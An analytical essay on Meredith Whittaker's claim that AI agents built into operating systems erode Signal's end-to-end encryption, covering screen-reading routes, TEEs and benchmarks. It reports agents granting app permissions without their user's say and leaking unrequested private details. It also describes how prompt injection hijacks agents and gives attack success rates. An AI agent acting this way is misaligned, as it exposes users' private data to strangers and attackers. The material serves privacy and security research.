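# Meredith Whittaker's argument that AI agents undermine privacy and encryption

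## What Whittaker argued and what encryption promises

Meredith Whittaker, president of Signal since September 2022, argues that AI agents undermine the privacy that encrypted messaging is meant to provide. Signal, a messaging app from a nonprofit foundation, encrypts conversations so that only the participants can read them.

An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks for its user by operating apps and services. It might find a restaurant, book a table and tell the guests. Whittaker objects that software able to do this must also be able to read what the apps hold, including private messages. She made this argument to a wide audience in March 2025 at SXSW, a technology and arts festival in Austin, Texas, and has revised it since, as Google, Apple and Microsoft built agents into phone and computer operating systems. The argument applies to more than one app, since WhatsApp,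 with more than two billion users, also relies on Signal's encryption, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*.

### What the encryption covers

End-to-end encryption means that only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt its messages. In outline, each phone generates a secret number, its private key, and sends Signal's server a public key computed from it. Each phone then combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both get the same shared secret. The server holds only the two public keys, and nobody knows a practical way to compute the secret from those.

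The phones use the shared secret to derive a fresh key *k* for each message. The sender's phone turns the message *m* into scrambled text, *c* = E(*k*, *m*), the server forwards *c*, and the recipient's phone recovers *m* = D(*k*, *c*). Anyone who has *c* without *k* learns almost nothing about the message beyond its rough length. The internet provider, a spy agency tapping a cable, Signal's own staff and a thief who copies Signal's servers therefore cannot read it. A court that orders Signal to hand over everything it has still won't get the text.

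The protection ends at the endpoints, the devices on either side of the conversation. The recipient's phone has to turn the scrambled text back into plaintext (readable, unencrypted data) so the recipient can read it on the screen.

A separate mechanism, the app sandbox, protects an app's data from other software on the same phone. iOS and Android give each app its own storage area and by default block apps from opening each other's files, so a game cannot open Signal's messages. In an interview at a UN conference in Geneva in July 2025, Whittaker explained that Signal cannot open the calendar either (Digital Watch, *Delegated decisions, amplified risks*, 2025). Apps can ask the user for access to particular things, such as the contact list or the camera, but not to the whole device. That requires root permission, the highest level of control, which Whittaker compared in Geneva to "the master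 key to your house." Desktop computers are less restrictive, and many programs there can open most of the user's files.

The operating system provides the sandbox and nearly everything else that a messaging app needs. Signal hands the text of a message to the system, which displays it. The system also passes along what the user types, shows notifications and stores files, so it handles every message as plaintext at several points. An app can keep its promise only if the system does these jobs without keeping a copy or passing one on. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, called the operating systems of Apple, Google and Microsoft "the oceans in which Signal, and other applications, must swim."

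### The argument at SXSW

The SXSW appearance, on March 7, 2025, was a keynote conversation with the podcast host Guy Kawasaki. The festival's listing, *A Conversation About Online Security and Confidentiality with Signal President Meredith Whittaker* (2025), advertised a discussion of secure communication and did not mention AI. Whittaker brought up AI as a threat to secure communication. TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says* quotes her as saying that companies were selling agents as a "magic genie bot," so that "your brain can sit in a jar" while the software does the work.

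She used an evening at a concert to explain what the genie would need. The agent would have to work across the whole device with "something that looks like root permission," and it would read each app's data "in the clear." A model powerful enough for the job would not run on the phone, she said, so the data would almost certainly go to a company's server and back. She argued that all this threatened to break the "blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system. The metaphor compares the separation between an app and the rest of the device to the lining of blood vessels that keeps most germs and toxins in the bloodstream out of the brain.

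The argument comes apart into five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. A useful agent must read and act across apps.
2. Doing so takes system-wide access.
3. The agent handles the data in plaintext.
4. Models capable enough for the work run on servers, not on the phone.
5. An app can therefore no longer guarantee privacy, however good its encryption.

An agent must work across apps almost by definition, and few of Whittaker's critics would dispute that. Her claim about system-wide access is more open to dispute. She used the word "root" loosely. When Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist* asked her to explain it in Geneva four months later, she said she was using the term "colloquially," because not every agent technically has root access, though every agent needs very deep access. This concession does little to weaken her argument, which requires only that the agent can get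 at the messages. Software that can read Signal's screen can do that without root access.

Her argument could also hold without the claim about servers. If a phone ran the whole model itself, the messages would stay out of any company's data center. That would be a real gain for the user, but a second copy of the messages might still sit in a store that Signal did not build and does not control. By November 2026 Whittaker was addressing both cases, writing that captured data becomes available to "whatever local database or remote server" the agent uses. Signal loses control of the messages in either case, but where the data goes determines how bad the loss is and who else can read them.

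Whittaker's own statements support different versions of the conclusion. Cukier asked her in Geneva whether she objected to agents as such or to the way companies were building them. She replied that agents were partly a marketing play by firms with expensive models and too little revenue, and then agreed that hers was "an implementation concern." Cukier had also suggested that Signal could stay outside the world of agents, as an app that people operate themselves. She went on to demand roughly that, in the form of a setting that lets developers tell the system that no agent may touch their app. If such a setting worked, an agent could book the restaurant without accessing Signal, and the conclusion would no longer follow. The Next Web presents her view as one of structural incompatibility between agents and end-to-end encryption. Her answer to Cukier amounts to a more modest claim that is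 easier to defend, that Signal cannot guarantee privacy on a system whose agents it cannot block.

### From agents in general to agents in the operating system

At SXSW, Whittaker talked about AI agents in general, and mostly about what one would need if somebody built it. By July, in Geneva, she was attributing the problem to the integration of agents "often at the operating system level." In a September 2025 essay for *The Economist*, quoted by The Next Web, she accused the makers of operating systems of "hollowing out" Signal's ability to guarantee privacy.

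That November, she extended her warning to everyone who builds apps for phones or computers. Agents were an "existential threat" to them, she told *Fortune* at the Slush technology conference in Helsinki (Nolan, 2025, *Signal's president warns AI agents are a threat to the internet's security*). She said an agent with access to Signal's contacts and messages "nullifies our reason for being," and she called the way companies were putting agents into operating systems "very reckless."

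Whittaker gave the fullest version of her argument in December 2025, when she and her Signal colleague Udbhav Tiwari spoke at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany. They argued in *AI Agent, AI Spy* that operating systems used to be "relatively neutral resource managers" and were turning into infrastructure that pursues its own goals under the control of the companies behind it. Their leading example was Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular screenshots so that users can search their past activity. They also named Google's Magic Cue and OpenAI's Atlas, which is a web browser rather than an operating system. They said an app's design makes no difference if the system can take a picture of a message before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted.

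At Davos in January 2026, Whittaker focused on attackers rather than companies. An agent gathers sensitive data in its context window, the text a model works from as it acts. If an attacker only has to hijack that window, she said, "our encryption no longer matters," according to Slashdot's *AI Agents 'Perilous' for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says* (2026). One way to hijack it is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent will read.

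In her Bloomberg interview in June 2026, Whittaker discussed Microsoft's assistant Copilot. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had predicted that it would be able to do a family's Christmas shopping by following the family's group chats to learn who wanted what. Whittaker listed the access this would require, from her credit card to her home address, and said that for Signal it "would constitute a kind of a backdoor," The Next Web reported. On October 28 she gave a starker warning, of "the elimination of the possibility to provide privacy" for anyone who builds apps as an "independent" developer. Nabil Benamar, a professor at Moulay Ismail University in Morocco, quotes the remark in CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy*.

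Much of this is repetition, but Whittaker's target shifted from agents that users might someday choose to install, in March 2025, to agents that came with the phone by late 2026. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reports that over the previous year both Google and Apple had released AI features in their operating systems that can read the contents of apps, in part by analyzing the screen. Whittaker's post of November 20, 2026 announced that Signal would block the assistants built into phones, but it also continued to warn about other companies' agents, such as Meta's Muse, which ask users for deep permissions during setup.

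The later version of the argument is stronger. People who install an agent and give it access to their messages have made a choice, perhaps a foolish one, that no messaging app could ever prevent. It is harder to say that people chose a feature that arrives with an update to the system every app runs on. The later version also shifts the focus to who can promise privacy, as shown by the word "independent" in the October remark and the phrase "independently guarantee privacy" in the November post. Signal might still be private on a phone whose maker behaves well, but the guarantee would then come from the maker rather than from Signal.

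### Whether "breaks" is the right word

Whittaker's strongest language suggests that agents defeat encryption. In their abstract, she and Tiwari write that system-level surveillance makes end-to-end encryption "effectively useless." Anyone with a background in cryptography is likely to object, because breaking a cipher means recovering the message without the key. An agent reading the screen doesn't break the cipher, since it reads a message that the recipient's phone has already decrypted for the recipient to see, as the designers intended.

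Encryption never protected messages while they were readable on a device. Malware on the phone could always copy the screen, and a recipient could always forward a message. Benamar, who shares most of Whittaker's worries, says that "encryption protects the pipe, not the endpoint." The companies that supply the software beneath an app have also long had a privileged position. Trusted kernels, for example, are small and highly privileged pieces of system software that few users have heard of. Cunningham of MIT Lincoln Laboratory and colleagues pointed out in *SoK: Privacy on Mobile Devices* (2016) that the suppliers of these kernels had the technical means to access most of the private data flowing through a device.

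Whittaker accepts the distinction when someone raises it. In Geneva, Cukier joked that Signal is private provided that you add only the right people to your group, apparently alluding to the American officials who had added a journalist to a Signal chat about air strikes that March. Whittaker answered, "I can't take responsibility for your thumbs." Her November 2026 post says that Signal's encryption protocol has held up under years of expert scrutiny and is formally verified, meaning that researchers have mathematically proved properties of it. She argues that the protocol is sound but no longer delivers the practical result that people use it for, because reading the decrypted text is becoming an ordinary function of the system.

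It seems to matter a lot that the access is ordinary. Malware has to get onto phones despite Apple and Google, which patch the holes it uses. When the software reading messages is a feature of the phone, the company that would otherwise block this access provides it. The 2016 survey described what privileged companies *could* do, and people who relied on Signal were reasonably betting that Apple and Google would not routinely go through their messages.

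How common screen-reading assistants are also matters, because a conversation is only as private as its least private phone. Suppose, for illustration, that one phone in a thousand carries spyware. The chance that a group of ten people has no infected phones is then about 99%. If instead one phone in five runs an assistant that reads the screen, and the members chose independently, the chance that none of the ten phones runs one is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, even though the encryption is the same.

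A commenter on Slashdot raised another objection after the Davos speech: on a modern system, with every app in its sandbox, an agent should see nothing of Signal unless Signal deliberately exposes it. This accurately describes how iOS and Android treat an app that tries to open another app's files. It does not refute Whittaker's later argument, because the operating system both enforces the sandbox and draws the screen, so the sandbox does not shut out an agent that is part of the operating system.

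The critics are right, however, that "effectively useless" is an overstatement. If Signal switched off encryption, every message would become readable to Signal, to anyone who broke into its servers and to any government with a court order, while an assistant on one person's phone exposes that person's conversations to the assistant and perhaps to the company behind it. Readers who took the phrase literally and went back to unencrypted messaging would be worse off.

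"Backdoor" is a closer fit than "useless," and Whittaker did hedge it with "a kind of." The nearest precedent is the long European dispute over scanning private messages for child sexual abuse material. Software that checks a message on the phone before encrypting it also leaves the cipher intact, but privacy advocates have still treated it as a breach of what end-to-end encryption promises. Whittaker has said that Signal would leave the EU rather than obey a law that compromised its encryption. Anyone who accepts the advocates' reasoning about scanners cannot dismiss her complaint about agents merely because the cipher is intact. One large difference is that a scanner serves the authorities, while an agent serves the person holding the phone, who may have wanted the help. The other people in the conversation did not ask for the agent and, as Benamar notes, have no way of knowing that it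 is there.

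## How an agent reaches messages after they are decrypted

Whittaker's first two premises are that a useful agent must work across apps and that this requires system-wide access. Her concert example is a good test of both. The user asks the agent to find a concert, buy tickets, put the date in the calendar and message friends about it.

### The concert errand, step by step

An agent can find a concert with a web search. It needs a city, a price limit and some idea of the user's taste, all of which the user can type in. If it also has to check which evenings are free, the calendar only needs to return the busy hours, without names or places.

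To buy the tickets, the agent needs an account with the seller and a way to pay, but not the card number. Payment systems such as Apple Pay give the seller a substitute number once the user has approved the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. Adding the concert to the calendar takes permission to write, which Android separates from permission to read. Since 2023, iOS has also let an app add events without reading the existing ones.

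The message to friends matters most for Signal. To send it, the agent has to supply one or two sentences and specify who should get them, but it does not have to read any earlier messages. Phones already have a share function that lets any app pass text to Signal, where the user then chooses the recipients. An agent that used this function would learn nothing about the user's conversations, including who the friends are.

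So the errand requires work across several apps, as the first premise says, but not system-wide access. The case for broad access is stronger once the friends reply. To pick an evening that suits everyone, the agent has to read their answers, and the Christmas shopping that Suleyman described would require it to read a family's group chats. Its access could still be limited, for example to one conversation from today onward, but it would have to read the messages that contain the information it needs.

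Agents usually get much more than this minimum because many work through the screen. Gemini, Google's assistant, can already order food and book rides by operating other companies' Android apps, and Google began rolling out similar abilities on Macs on November 19, 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning*). An agent that sent the concert message this way would open Signal and see the list of recent conversations, with a line from each, and then the latest messages in the chat it chose. Builders like this method because it works with any app, whether or not its developer cooperates. *CAPED* (2026) criticizes the common assumption that the model may see everything on the screen, and proposes a filter that shows a phone agent only the parts its task requires.

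### Six routes to the text

The products on sale by late 2026 reach message text in at least six ways, which differ a lot in how much they expose.

| Route | Example | Permission needed | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic screen recording | Microsoft Recall | The user turns the feature on once | Messages shown on screen, kept in a searchable history |
| Screen reading on request | Siri AI, Gemini | The user enables and calls the assistant | Messages on screen at that moment |
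| Notifications | Gemini's Utilities feature | Notification access | Sender and preview of new messages |
| Connection offered by the app | Gemini with WhatsApp | The user links the two | The message being sent and its recipient |
| Accessibility permission | Meta's Muse, as Signal describes it | The user grants it during setup | Text on screen, and any chat the software can open |
| Files on disk | ChatGPT plug-in for Apple Messages | On a Mac, typically Full Disk Access | Stored message history |

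Microsoft's Recall takes a snapshot of a Windows PC's screen every few seconds when the contents have changed. Software on the PC then extracts the text from each image and adds it to a searchable database. When Microsoft announced the feature in May 2024, security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, found that a preview version kept this database in an unencrypted file, so any malware running under the user's account could have copied months of activity at once.

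Microsoft delayed Recall's release, made it optional and redesigned its storage. Recall now encrypts the snapshots with keys protected by the computer's security chip, and decrypts them in an isolated area of memory after the user signs in with a face scan, fingerprint or PIN. These changes make the history much harder to steal, but do little to address Signal's complaint that the history exists. A message that Signal deletes after an hour can survive in a snapshot, and the sender cannot control whether it does. In 2025, Signal therefore blocked Recall from capturing its window.

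**Reading on request.** In June 2026, Apple announced Siri AI with "onscreen awareness and personal context understanding" (Apple, 2026). A user looking at a message about a concert can ask Siri to act on it without copying anything. Gemini has a similar ability on Android. This exposes less than Recall does, since the assistant reads the screen when someone calls on it. But people may call on it more often than they realize. Klosowski (2026) points out in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* that iOS 27 merges Siri with Spotlight, the phone's search function, so pulling down the screen to look for an app now also invokes Siri. It is hard to establish from outside what the assistants keep afterward. Whittaker writes that Signal's developers spent months on forensic investigations of both systems because the documentation was so thin.

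An agent can reach new messages through notifications, which usually show the sender's name and the first lines of text. Before Siri AI came out, the Electronic Frontier Foundation found that Gemini could not read notifications by default, but that a user could let its Utilities feature read, summarize and answer them, including those from Signal and WhatsApp. Apple's software could also read notifications aloud and summarize them. Notifications expose incoming messages but not older history, and Signal users can prevent this exposure by hiding message text in notifications.

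Android users can link Gemini to WhatsApp and have it send messages for them. If a user asks Gemini to tell Jason that a meeting is off, Gemini writes the message and passes it to WhatsApp. According to the EFF, the Gemini app does not have access to the text inside secure messaging apps by default. Google does receive the message that Gemini writes, which reduces the user's privacy, but the connection shows that a commercial assistant can do the last step in Whittaker's example, sending a message, without seeing the conversation. Signal offers no such connection.

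Screen readers for blind users rely on accessibility permissions, which let them read the text and position of everything on the screen and often press buttons. An agent with the same permissions can do the same things. Whittaker writes that agents like Meta's Muse often get their deep access through accessibility settings, which then act as a "skeleton key." The agent can read only what is on the screen, but it can bring up nearly anything by tapping and scrolling.

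**Files.** On August 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a plug-in that lets ChatGPT read, summarize, draft and send messages in Apple's Messages app on a Mac. Users can approve each message or let ChatGPT send them automatically, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* (2026). Messages keeps its history in a database on the Mac, which a program can open if the user has granted it Full Disk Access, a permission that covers nearly all of the user's files. Apple provides no official way for other software to read that history, so the plug-in presumably reads the database directly. Whittaker lists the file system among the ways to reach messages that Signal's screenshot blocking does not prevent.

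### Is it root access?

None of these six routes requires root permission in the technical sense, as Whittaker conceded in Geneva. Software with root permission can open Signal's private storage, copy its encryption keys and alter the operating system. Ordinary iPhones and Android phones do not give any app that power, and an accessibility agent cannot do any of those things.

Whittaker's phrase "something that looks like root permission" fits some routes to messages better than others. An accessibility agent has something close to root access for messages. It cannot steal Signal's keys, but it hardly needs them if it can open each chat and read it. Recall gradually collects much the same text. Notification access is considerably narrower, and the WhatsApp connection is nothing like root. Her weaker claim in Geneva, that every agent needs very deep access, is therefore still too strong, although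 it describes agents that work through the screen quite well.

The word "root" fits a phone's built-in assistants awkwardly for a different reason. The operating system grants root as a permission, and Siri AI is part of the operating system.

Apple has made an argument close to Whittaker's, though about other companies' assistants. It withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the European Union, and Apple (2026) blamed regulators for rejecting "solutions that preserve privacy and security." Apple says the regulators read the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, as requiring Apple to give any AI system almost unlimited access to a device and let it act there unsupervised. This is only Apple's version of the regulators' view, and Apple has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out. Still, the law is meant to give competitors the same access that Apple's own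 services have, so if equal treatment would give them almost unlimited access, Siri AI's own access must be considerable.

### Whether narrow permissions could do the job

The pieces needed for the concert errand already exist: a calendar that accepts new events without revealing old ones, a payment system that asks for approval and a share function that passes on text. Klosowski (2026) reports in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* that iOS 27.2 lets users exclude apps from Siri AI, which shows that Apple's assistant can work with parts of the phone closed to it. A company that built its agent on narrow permissions would mostly lose reach. The agent could use only the apps whose developers had built a connection, and it would keep stopping to ask the user for things.

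Companies are tempted to avoid those interruptions by letting the agent answer for the user, which undoes much of the protection. In *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), researchers inserted Android-style permission requests into ordinary phone tasks and recorded how agents built on four models responded. In one task, a clock app requested microphone access while the agent was setting an alarm, supposedly so the user could stop alarms by voice. A careful agent would refuse the request or ask its user.

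The agents' decisions depended on which app appeared to be asking. While working on a calendar task, they granted a request in 26 of 32 trials when it appeared to come from the calendar, and in none of 32 when the same request appeared to come from a music app. Their suspicion of the music app was sensible, but they trusted the calendar too readily, since the permission and the stated reason were identical. Instructions to be more careful helped some models and made others refuse legitimate requests. The researchers suggest separating the software that does the task from whatever approves permissions, and the user is the obvious choice to approve them.

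Narrow permissions would be enough for many errands, including the ones Whittaker describes, if a person grants them, but not for an assistant that is supposed to work out what the family wants for Christmas without being told. Companies are selling that kind of assistant, so Whittaker's second premise describes the market better than it describes what agents need in principle.

### Many apps' data in one agent

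The app sandbox limits the damage when an app is compromised, so a criminal who takes over a game gets only the game's data. It also keeps each app from seeing what the others hold. A calendar might hold a clinic appointment, a shopping app a pharmacy order, and Signal a worried message to a sister. An agent that reads all three has a fairly complete account of the person's illness.

Siri AI has a layer that Apple calls the "system orchestrator", which coordinates a searchable index of the user's data, information on the screen and tools that act inside apps, according to Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*. This combination is deliberate and makes the assistant useful, but it also means that private facts can leak through an action in an unrelated app if the agent mishandles them or an attacker takes control of it.

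*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) measured how carelessly web agents handle private information. The researchers gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, a shopping site and a code-sharing site. Each task came with invented private material, such as a chat or an email thread, that mixed relevant facts with sensitive ones the task didn't require. In one task, an agent asked to comment on a colleague's code mentioned another person's upcoming absence in the comment. A second AI model checked everything the agents wrote for such leaks.

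The agents leaked irrelevant private facts in about 10% to 46% of tasks, depending on the model, even though none of these tests involved an attacker. Detailed privacy instructions with worked examples reduced this to between 6% and 18%, but the agents also completed fewer tasks. Most leaks occurred when the agent had to write something long. In 89 of the 96 tasks that called for a forum post, at least one of the models leaked private information. Asking an agent to write a short note about a concert is safer, especially if the agent has not read the rest of the chat.

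Newer models have the same weakness. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, ran five models through 300 tasks on ten imitation Android apps, including one modeled on the ticketing service Eventbrite. Agents had to ask before using sensitive data such as a phone number, and the apps recorded everything the agents typed, even in forms they never submitted. The models completed 50% to 83% of the tasks, but only 22% to 48% of the tasks were completed in a way that met the researchers' privacy standard. The most persistent fault was filling in optional personal details, such as a date of birth, because the form had a space for them. Tang and colleagues did not test messaging, so their results are better evidence of agents' general habits than of how agents would behave with Signal.

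### Prompt injection

Prompt injection adds an attacker, who hides instructions in content the agent reads. This can work because a language model receives its user's request and the content it is working on as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that every web page, embedded document and advertisement could carry hidden instructions, and that a browser agent can do a great deal of harm if an attacker influences it. Chats could carry them too, since strangers can send messages. An agent that can read Signal, browse the web and send text has access to the secrets an attacker wants and a way to send them out.

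*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), the standard test from that year, set realistic limits on attackers, who could post ordinary content on copies of a forum and a code-sharing site but not control the sites. The attackers had 21 goals, such as stealing access keys or deleting a project, while the user had asked the agent for something harmless. Agents started to follow the planted instructions in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and setup, but carried out the attacker's whole plan in only 0% to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security by incompetence" because the agents were often not capable enough to finish the attack, and they warned that more capable agents could be more dangerous.

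That has come true only in part, because developers have also trained models to resist. Average resistance across many models is still poor. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2026) reports that attackers diverted six models in 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models that worked by typing commands on a computer. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. However, many of those models were small or old, and even the newest of them were well behind the best models of late 2026. A model's score on a general knowledge test was only weakly related to its resistance.

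The best recent models resist attacks much better. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, resisted every attack in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous Opus model. *APEX-Harm* (2026) tested agents in a harder setting, shared professional workspaces. Attacks of several kinds succeeded there in 8% of cases on average against Opus 5 and in 20% against the smaller Sonnet 5, and these were the two most robust models overall. Several models in that test resisted planted instructions well but were far more likely to run a harmful script without checking what it did.

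How an agent reaches its data also seems to affect the risk. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings. In a restricted coding environment, every attack failed. When the model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Opus 5 has since improved on these results, but the comparison is a reason not to give agents access to the screen when a narrower connection would do. It also shows why a low success rate per attempt is only partly reassuring, since an attacker can send the same message to a million phones for almost nothing.

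## Where the messages are processed and who can read them there

At SXSW, Whittaker said that an agent would have to read messages in plaintext because there is "no model to do that encrypted," and that this would almost certainly happen on a company's server. Running the model on the phone would avoid sending messages to a server, and a model that could compute on encrypted data would not need plaintext. For their heavier AI work, Apple and Meta have instead turned to servers with sealed-off hardware that even they are not supposed to be able to look into. The model still processes the messages in plaintext on a server, but the companies say that nobody there can read them.

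### Running the model on the phone

A phone's memory limits the size of the model it can run. A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, and storing *N* of them at *b* bits each takes *N* × *b* / 8 bytes. Three billion parameters at 4 bits take 1.5 gigabytes, which a phone with 8 or 12 gigabytes of memory can spare. A trillion take 500 gigabytes. Memory speed also limits the model's size, because the processor has to read the parameters for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes. If a phone can read 60 gigabytes per second from memory, the three-billion-parameter model can write at most 40 tokens per second. A model ten times as large could write at most four, even if it fit in the phone's memory.

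Models the size of Apple's 2025 on-device model, which had about three billion parameters, can summarize a chat, suggest a reply or pick a date out of a message. In the concert errand, a phone could write the note to the friends and read their answers without a server. Running the whole errand is harder, because the agent has to interpret unfamiliar screens, recover from its mistakes and keep track of a lot of text, which takes up memory. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) call AI that runs entirely on the device "less concerning," but accept that some features need more computing than a phone can supply.

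Whittaker's premise about servers was therefore too broad as a claim about useful AI in general, but about right for the ambitious agents that companies were advertising in late 2026. Small models keep improving, so more of the work will probably move to the phone. A weak model on the phone might keep messages away from the company but be easier for a stranger to trick. In the APEX-Harm tests, attacks succeeded more than twice as often against the smaller of two Claude models as against the larger one. Both models are far too big for a phone, so this is only weak evidence about the models that would run on one.

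Users cannot easily tell where a request is processed. Apple's software handles some requests on the phone and sends others to Apple's servers, without prompting the user first. Since 2024, people have been able to export a log of the requests that left their iPhone, but only after those requests have been sent. Samsung offers a setting that keeps AI processing on the phone, but turning it on disables some features. Users of any phone can also turn on airplane mode to see which features still work.

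### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In one early scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum:

E(*a*) × E(*b*) = E(*a* + *b*)

A payroll company could add up encrypted salaries this way and return a total that only its client could decrypt, without learning what anyone earns. In 2009, the cryptographer Craig Gentry showed how to add and multiply encrypted numbers as many times as necessary, which is enough for any computation. A language model's calculations are almost all additions and multiplications, so in principle a server could run the model on an encrypted message and send back an encrypted reply.

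This method requires too much computation for large models. The encryption hides each number by mixing in random noise, which grows with every operation, and most with multiplication. The server has to run a slow step to reduce the noise before it corrupts the answer, and a large model does billions of multiplications for every token. If, for illustration, the encryption made the work 10,000 times slower, a two-second reply would take more than five hours. In *AI Assistants*, de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues judge the method impractical for AI models because of the computation it requires. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, lists it among "expensive, esoteric techniques."

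With an agent, the phone would also have to decrypt the model's output and carry out every step, because a server cannot act on output it cannot read. Whittaker's remark that no model can do the job on encrypted data is wrong in theory but true in practice.

### One request through a sealed server

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-protected part of a computer, designed so that even the computer's operator cannot read what it is processing. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that stay inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes the benefit as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it.

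Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, its sealed servers for requests too demanding for an iPhone to process, in June 2024. Meta followed in April 2025 with Private Processing, initially to summarize WhatsApp messages and help people write them. On May 13, 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which extends that system to whole conversations with its assistant, Meta AI.

Suppose a WhatsApp user opens Incognito Chat and asks about a worrying symptom. The law professors Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, explain how the system is meant to work, which in outline is as follows:

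1. The phone contacts Meta through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. The relay can see who is asking but not what they ask, and Meta's gateway receives encrypted data without the person's identity.
2. The phone requests an attestation, a statement signed by the server's hardware that identifies the code running in the TEE. The hardware computes a fingerprint of that code, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it.
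3. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of the versions Meta has publicly logged. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that it shares only with the TEE.
5. The TEE decrypts the question, runs the model on the plaintext and encrypts the answer.
6. The TEE sends the answer back and erases the exchange from its memory, without having written anything to disk.

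Both of Whittaker's premises hold at step 5, where a model reads plaintext on a company's server. Her conclusion depends on whether anyone else can read it there. Signal's server never has the key to a conversation, but here a machine in Meta's data center has it while processing the request, and the user relies on the chip, its manufacturer, the code and the relay. Christakis and Swire write that Apple's system follows essentially the same pattern. However, Apple also designs the chips in its servers, so the same company runs and secures them.

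Auditors have found serious faults in Meta's system. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit that found 28 issues, eight of them severe, by Christakis and Swire's count. In one, whoever controlled the server could have supplied false tables describing its hardware and then read the protected memory. Meta fixed all eight before release. Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs "aren't a silver bullet," because any input the fingerprint leaves out can become a way to attack the system. A second firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days reviewing the message-summary feature and confirmed from the source code that it keeps nothing. The firm also warned that users are anonymous only as long as Meta and the relay don't cooperate to identify them.

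### What the guarantee requires

Whether all this preserves end-to-end encryption depends on how strictly one defines the guarantee. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025; first released in December 2024) uses a very strict definition, under which an outsider who knows the length of a message must be unable to guess anything about its content noticeably better than by chance. Learning the message's first letter or a one-line summary of it would be a breach.

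From this they derive four tests for AI features. The first, on training, forbids using encrypted messages to train a model that other people share, because the model can memorize the messages and reveal them to someone else. Under the processing test, messages should be processed on the users' own devices where possible. If they are processed elsewhere, no third party may be able to see or use the content without breaking the encryption, and the content may be used only to fulfill the request of the user it came from.

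Under the researchers' disclosure test, a messaging company should not call its service end-to-end encrypted without qualification if a third party uses the content of conversations by default. Under their last test, consent, AI features should generally be off until a user turns them on, and companies also have to consider the consent of everyone else in a group.

Private Processing does well on training, since Meta says it does not train on anything from the TEE. It also does well on the rule that content may be used only for the user's own request. It is harder to say whether it keeps messages from third parties. Some of the same researchers concluded in Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* that TEEs fall short of the strict guarantee. This seems right, because someone who found a flaw in the hardware could read a message without breaking any encryption, which the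 processing test is meant to rule out.

A participant in a Privacy Guides forum thread, *Signal's Creator Is Helping Encrypt Meta AI*, thought that calling a system like Meta's end-to-end encrypted was similar to Zoom's false claim that its video calls were. The comparison is harsh, because Zoom's servers had access to the keys and Meta has worked hard to keep its staff from getting them. But "end-to-end encrypted" would mislead people if one of the ends were a computer in Meta's data center.

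### Whether TEEs are good enough for messages

Christakis and Swire consider Incognito Chat the most significant structural change in chatbot privacy in two years. Before it, anything a WhatsApp user asked Meta AI reached Meta in readable form, and only the company's policies limited what it did with those messages. Incognito Chat is designed to prevent Meta from reading them. Christakis and Swire describe it as the closest available option to ordinary end-to-end encryption when a server has to do the computing, but they don't claim the two are equivalent.

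They also describe what Meta gave up. Incognito Chat handles only text and forgets a conversation when the user leaves it. Meta cannot review conversations for signs of danger. Safety software inside the TEE can make the assistant refuse a request, but Meta does not learn of the refusal. Meta may benefit from not knowing, since many lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew.

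Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, regards that kind of review as part of the problem. Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*, reports that he opposes AI companies watching their users in the name of safety. Marlinspike runs Confer, an assistant that also relies on TEEs, and its maker says only the user can read the conversations. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* gives another reason to welcome such services, since people who don't feel safe asking an assistant about a symptom may not ask at all.

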